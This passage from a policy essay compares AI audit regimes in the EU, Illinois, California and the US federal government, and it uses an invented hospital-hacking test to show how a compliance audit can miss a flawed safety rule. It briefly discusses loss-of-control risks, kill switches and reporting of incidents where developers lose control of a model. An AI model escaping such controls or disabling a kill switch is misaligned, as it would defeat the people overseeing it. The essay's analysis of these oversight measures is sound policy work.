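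| California AB 1405 and SB 813 (no duty to have an audit) | The developer | A registered auditor or an IVO | Process in a compliance audit, the system's risks in an IVO's assessment | The developer | A compliance auditor suggests remedies, which these laws don't oblige the developer to adopt |
| California's November 2026 recommendations (not law) | The developer | A licensed IVO, perhaps assigned by the state | Process and system, from training onwards | The developer | A court could restrict further development |
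| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | The developer | A licensed verifier | Whether the developer has adequately reduced catastrophic risk | Probably the developer | The government could act if a catastrophe were imminent |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | An outside auditor | Internal controls | The company | No legal penalty |

### The EU: self-assessment for most high-risk systems

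The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or judge whether someone should get a loan. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must write technical documentation, run a quality system and complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. Article 43 determines who does the assessment:

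- For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education and credit, the developer assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the developer may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment.
- For AI in a product that already needs an outside check under certain other EU laws, that check also covers the AI Act's requirements.

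A company that sells software for sorting CVs can therefore review its own file, sign a declaration and start selling. ISO/IEC calls this a first-party check. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the software goes on sale, though the authorities can demand it later and order the company to withdraw the software. If the morphine pump used AI to control the dose, a notified body would have to assess it, because infusion pumps already need that assessment.

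Under the rule for biometric systems, the standard replaces some of the outside checker's work. This makes sense if the standard is good, since a committee has then already argued about what could go wrong. But the developer decides whether it has applied the standard fully. It also makes the first judgement on whether a system on the list poses too little risk to count as high-risk, and must document its reasons. IEC 61508 has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer's own hazard analysis helps determine how independent its assessor must be.

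The AI Act requires notified bodies to do more than TÜV Rheinland had to do for PIP. They examine the quality system and the technical documentation, and can get access to the system's training and test data. If the developer's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. They can also ask for access to the model, including its parameters, when other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

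The developer chooses and pays the notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority does the assessment instead. The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting work that could compromise their independence.

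None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the official standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, every developer of such a system will need an outside assessment.

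### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

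Of the regimes in the table, the Code requires the document most like an assurance case. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report that explains in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under a similar rule, the maker of the morphine pump would have had to write down its assumption about the strength of the pharmacy's solution.

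Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

1. The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
2. The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

A developer that relies on the second exception must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but the developer sets the terms of the work and so has some control over whether anyone suitable applies.

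The Code has outsiders test the model but doesn't require them to review the justification, which only the AI Office has to receive. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than METR's at Anthropic, but they depend on the Office having staff who can tell a good justification from a bad one.

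### Illinois: an annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act largely follows earlier laws in California and New York but adds a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the Act covers developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

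Each of these developers writes and publishes a safety framework. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address, among other things, how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack, governs itself, uses outside evaluators and deals with the risks of models it uses only internally.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency enforce the law. Members of the public can't sue under it.

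The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer may not hire an auditor with which it shares a financial interest. In an article carried by The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski point out that the rules set no further qualifications, and that no licence, register or professional body exists through which a bad auditor could be disciplined. They run an AI assurance company and would benefit from the new profession they want, but their description of the gap seems right.

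The Malackowskis also doubt that any existing organisation is well suited to audit developers. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls but have to acquire expertise in AI. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and don't usually certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers, which the Malackowskis say the Act forbids for auditors. A research relationship isn't necessarily a shared financial interest, though, so METR, which takes no payment from developers, might well be eligible.

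### How a developer can pass the audit with a bad plan

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worries its new model could help criminals break into hospital computers. The developer's framework requires staff to have the model attack a simulated hospital network 200 times. If fewer than 20 per cent of the attacks succeed, a committee may approve the model's release.

| The framework requires | The auditor finds |
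|---|---|
| 200 tests before release | Complete logs of 200 tests |
| A success rate below 20 per cent | 20 successes, or 10 per cent |
| Approval by the safety committee | Signed minutes, dated before the release |
| Different people to run the tests and approve the release | Two separate teams |

The developer did everything it had promised and its controls worked, so it passes the audit. But a real criminal can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed is

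1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The model is therefore quite likely to get into the hospital's network, although every document the auditor read was accurate. The rule is flawed because it measures success on a single attempt, when the danger comes from repeated attempts. A model with a 19 per cent chance of success on each attempt would also have passed, and it would get in within 20 attempts about 99 per cent of the time.

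An assessor who examined the argument would ask why a success rate below 20 per cent makes the model safe to release, but an auditor who checks compliance has no obvious reason to ask this. The Illinois auditor also has to check compliance with the Act itself, so it should notice if the framework ignored a topic the Act requires. A bold auditor might argue that tests with one attempt don't count as assessing a catastrophic risk. But an audit firm following ordinary standards would probably be reluctant to replace the developer's technical judgement with its own.

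The auditor would also have to report a failure if the committee had discussed the results properly but forgotten to sign the minutes, even though the missing signature would not make the model more dangerous.

Compliance audits can still catch serious problems. A developer in a hurry might skip half the tests or release the model before the committee meets, and without an audit, outsiders would have no way to know. An auditor who had checked the Nimrod's safety case against the plan for writing it would have noticed how many hazards were still open.

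### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California took the opposite approach to Illinois. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to have it audited. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors.

AB 1405 creates a public register. Once its ban on unregistered auditors takes effect, on 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the controls and processes a developer needs in order to comply with state law. The full text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Its main rules on independence are:

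- An auditor may not audit a developer if the two have ties of any kind, including through money, business or employment, that would reasonably be expected to make the auditor less independent or objective. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the developer.
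- Individuals may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the developer while they are taking part in the audit.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer in a position with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

The audit team must also have the necessary skills among its members and exercise impartial judgement. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules.

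The rule about jobs has a gap, because an auditor can start talking to the developer about a job days after signing a favourable report. Earlier versions of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after finishing the audit, but the final law dropped this. The rule about business relationships is stricter. To do a covered audit of Anthropic, for example, Accenture would have to explain why the two companies' joint business group would not reasonably be expected to affect its judgement.

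The auditor's report to the developer must state the results, what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in the access or evidence it had. Where appropriate, it must also describe measures that would fix each deficiency. Froome distinguished between explaining a problem and writing the answer, and describing a fix comes close to writing the answer. If the suggestion is detailed enough, the auditor may have to judge its own design in the next year's audit, which the law forbids.

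SB 813 creates a second, optional tier. A state body, the Government Operations Agency, will designate some auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) tells the agency to consider, among other things, whether an IVO:

- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates
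- is otherwise free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions
- manages conflicts of interest so that financial relationships don't affect its judgement.

An IVO may take payment from the company at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a more agreeable IVO next year. The false pollution reports in Gujarat show how strong the incentive to please the company can be. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must cover conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

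The California legislature considered distinguishing more explicitly between compliance and safety. Under an earlier version of SB 813, a covered audit could be either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final definition includes only the compliance check. But the final law also says that an IVO need not do compliance audits, so an IVO could probably assess only whether a model is dangerous.

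### The governor's order and his experts

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom decided the timetable was too slow. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency new deadlines.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

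The order doesn't change the date of the ban on unregistered auditors. If the agency meets its deadline, the register will open a month before the Illinois audits begin. Illinois developers could use it to find an auditor, although Illinois law doesn't require them to.

The order also asked for recommendations, developed with national experts, on whether California should go further. It raised four possibilities:

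1. Embed IVOs in the offices of all large frontier developers.
2. Have the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified, using standards that an IVO considers adequate.
3. Require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works.
4. Make developers report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model.

The agency published its answer on 18 November, after consulting four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the experts recommended mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and baseline standards set by the state. Under the order's second possibility, the verifier would have decided which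 standard was good enough. With a state standard, regulators could instead require every developer to test its models with repeated attempts, and the framework in the example above would fail.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations. The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. It should consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose. Developers would still pay the auditors' fees, plus a surcharge to fund a public computing service. They would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days now.

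In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes how the checks would get legal force. Evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their unredacted findings. A developer would have to prove that it complied. If it couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop its models further until it did. That is closer to the position of an infusion pump maker, which can't sell a pump until it has satisfied FDA.

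Wiblin strongly supports the plan but says that none of it is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the report, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention its proposal to let the state limit the computing power developers use for automated AI research. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. The legislature could avoid this delay with a two-thirds vote for an urgent measure, or shorten it by passing the law in a special session.

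### Congress and the White House

The FRONTIER Act would bring licensed verifiers into federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for such verification, says the bill sets one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", without prescribing a test method. The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field".

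Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make a company close a gap in its safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Otherwise, a verifier could find a serious weakness a year before it caused any harm, and the government might have little power to act on the report.

The bill had not become law by early December. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called for a committee vote in September. Wiblin thinks federal rules of this kind would have to survive a presidential veto, and that Congress doesn't yet have the votes to override one.

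President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord's terms, which include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that receives a bad audit therefore faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

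### Should private verifiers compete?

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act, and to some extent SB 813, comes partly from a 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield, a law professor who later advised Newsom, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They propose roughly the following:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes.
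3. Developers must buy regulatory services from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The government monitors the private regulators and can take away their licences.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and government agencies lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. They think private regulators could hire better engineers and would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper, more accurate tests. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, similarly says the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

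This is the argument Robens and Cullen made for goal-based regulation in Britain, except that a private firm does the reviewing instead of the regulator. It has some force, since a law that specified how to test a model in 2024 would probably be useless now. But it supports flexible methods more than it supports competition for customers, because a public agency could also update its tests without new legislation.

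In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competition would make the checks worse. He thinks a verifier that developers can choose will do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and price, and he compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008. He also thinks customers won't correct the problem, though they might in other markets. A home buyer wants the house to meet the fire code, but much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the customer, so a company that buys AI may see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

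Supporters of licensing can answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence, but this depends on the government being able to notice leniency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each client of a careful verifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, while each client of a lenient one has a 1 in 100 chance. If each verifier has four clients for five years, the careful one has a 98 per cent chance of having no catastrophes among its clients. The lenient one has an 82 per cent chance, even though its clients are ten times as dangerous. The government will probably see no difference between the two verifiers until a catastrophe has happened.

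Fast and complete reporting of smaller incidents could reveal a difference sooner. Regulators could also give verifiers models with known flaws, or have a second team repeat some of their tests. But the threat to revoke a licence is weaker if there are only a few verifiers. Scholl says governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid only $745,000 in fines. A state with three qualified verifiers would be similarly reluctant to close one.

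Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, but says this would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. Random assignment would certainly end competition for developers' approval, but verifiers could still compete for the government's approval if the state gave more work or better pay to those that found the most planted flaws. Gujarat's reform worked a little like this, though a judgement about catastrophic risk is much harder to check than a smoke reading.

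According to Scholl, Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers, whereas a verifier under Fathom's proposal could only stop working for a developer that ignored it, and lose the income.

### Who pays, and what evaluators avoid saying

Some of the legislators who wrote these laws share Scholl's worry. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies "to let us back in". She asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. METR doesn't take the developers' money, so changing how evaluators are paid would not remove all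 of the pressure.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed this idea. The fund would work best if the state also assigned the evaluators, as the November recommendations suggest. The California plan would give evaluators a legal right of access, which would deal with the pressure that Saurous described.

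Bauer-Kahan also fears that companies will commission tests for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is less sure. He and his colleagues found that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to satisfy the law, and that this can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Both could be right, because a requirement would force reluctant developers to have an audit but might make the audits of more willing ones less useful.

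### Does an audit protect the developer in court?

If audits are voluntary, developers need a reason to pay for them, and protection from lawsuits is an obvious one. The version of SB 813 that proposed certifying models, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have offered this protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could still have tried to prove otherwise.

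People who sue for negligence usually have to prove a lack of care anyway, so the presumption's main effect would have been to make the certificate strong evidence for the developer. The presumption would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive, because their certificates would have been easier to get and just as useful in court. An outsider without access to the developer's records would have struggled to show that the certifier had been careless.

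The legislature removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm from an AI system. A law firm's summary on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The wording mentions only that an audit took place, not whether the developer passed. In the hospital example, the developer's lawyers could tell the court that it had commissioned an audit and that the result was clean. The hospital's lawyers could reply that the auditor never asked whether a test with one attempt was adequate. If the auditor had raised the question and the developer had ignored it, the report would help the hospital. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep such records for at least ten years. Some developers may therefore decide it is safer not to ask for an audit until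 a law requires one.
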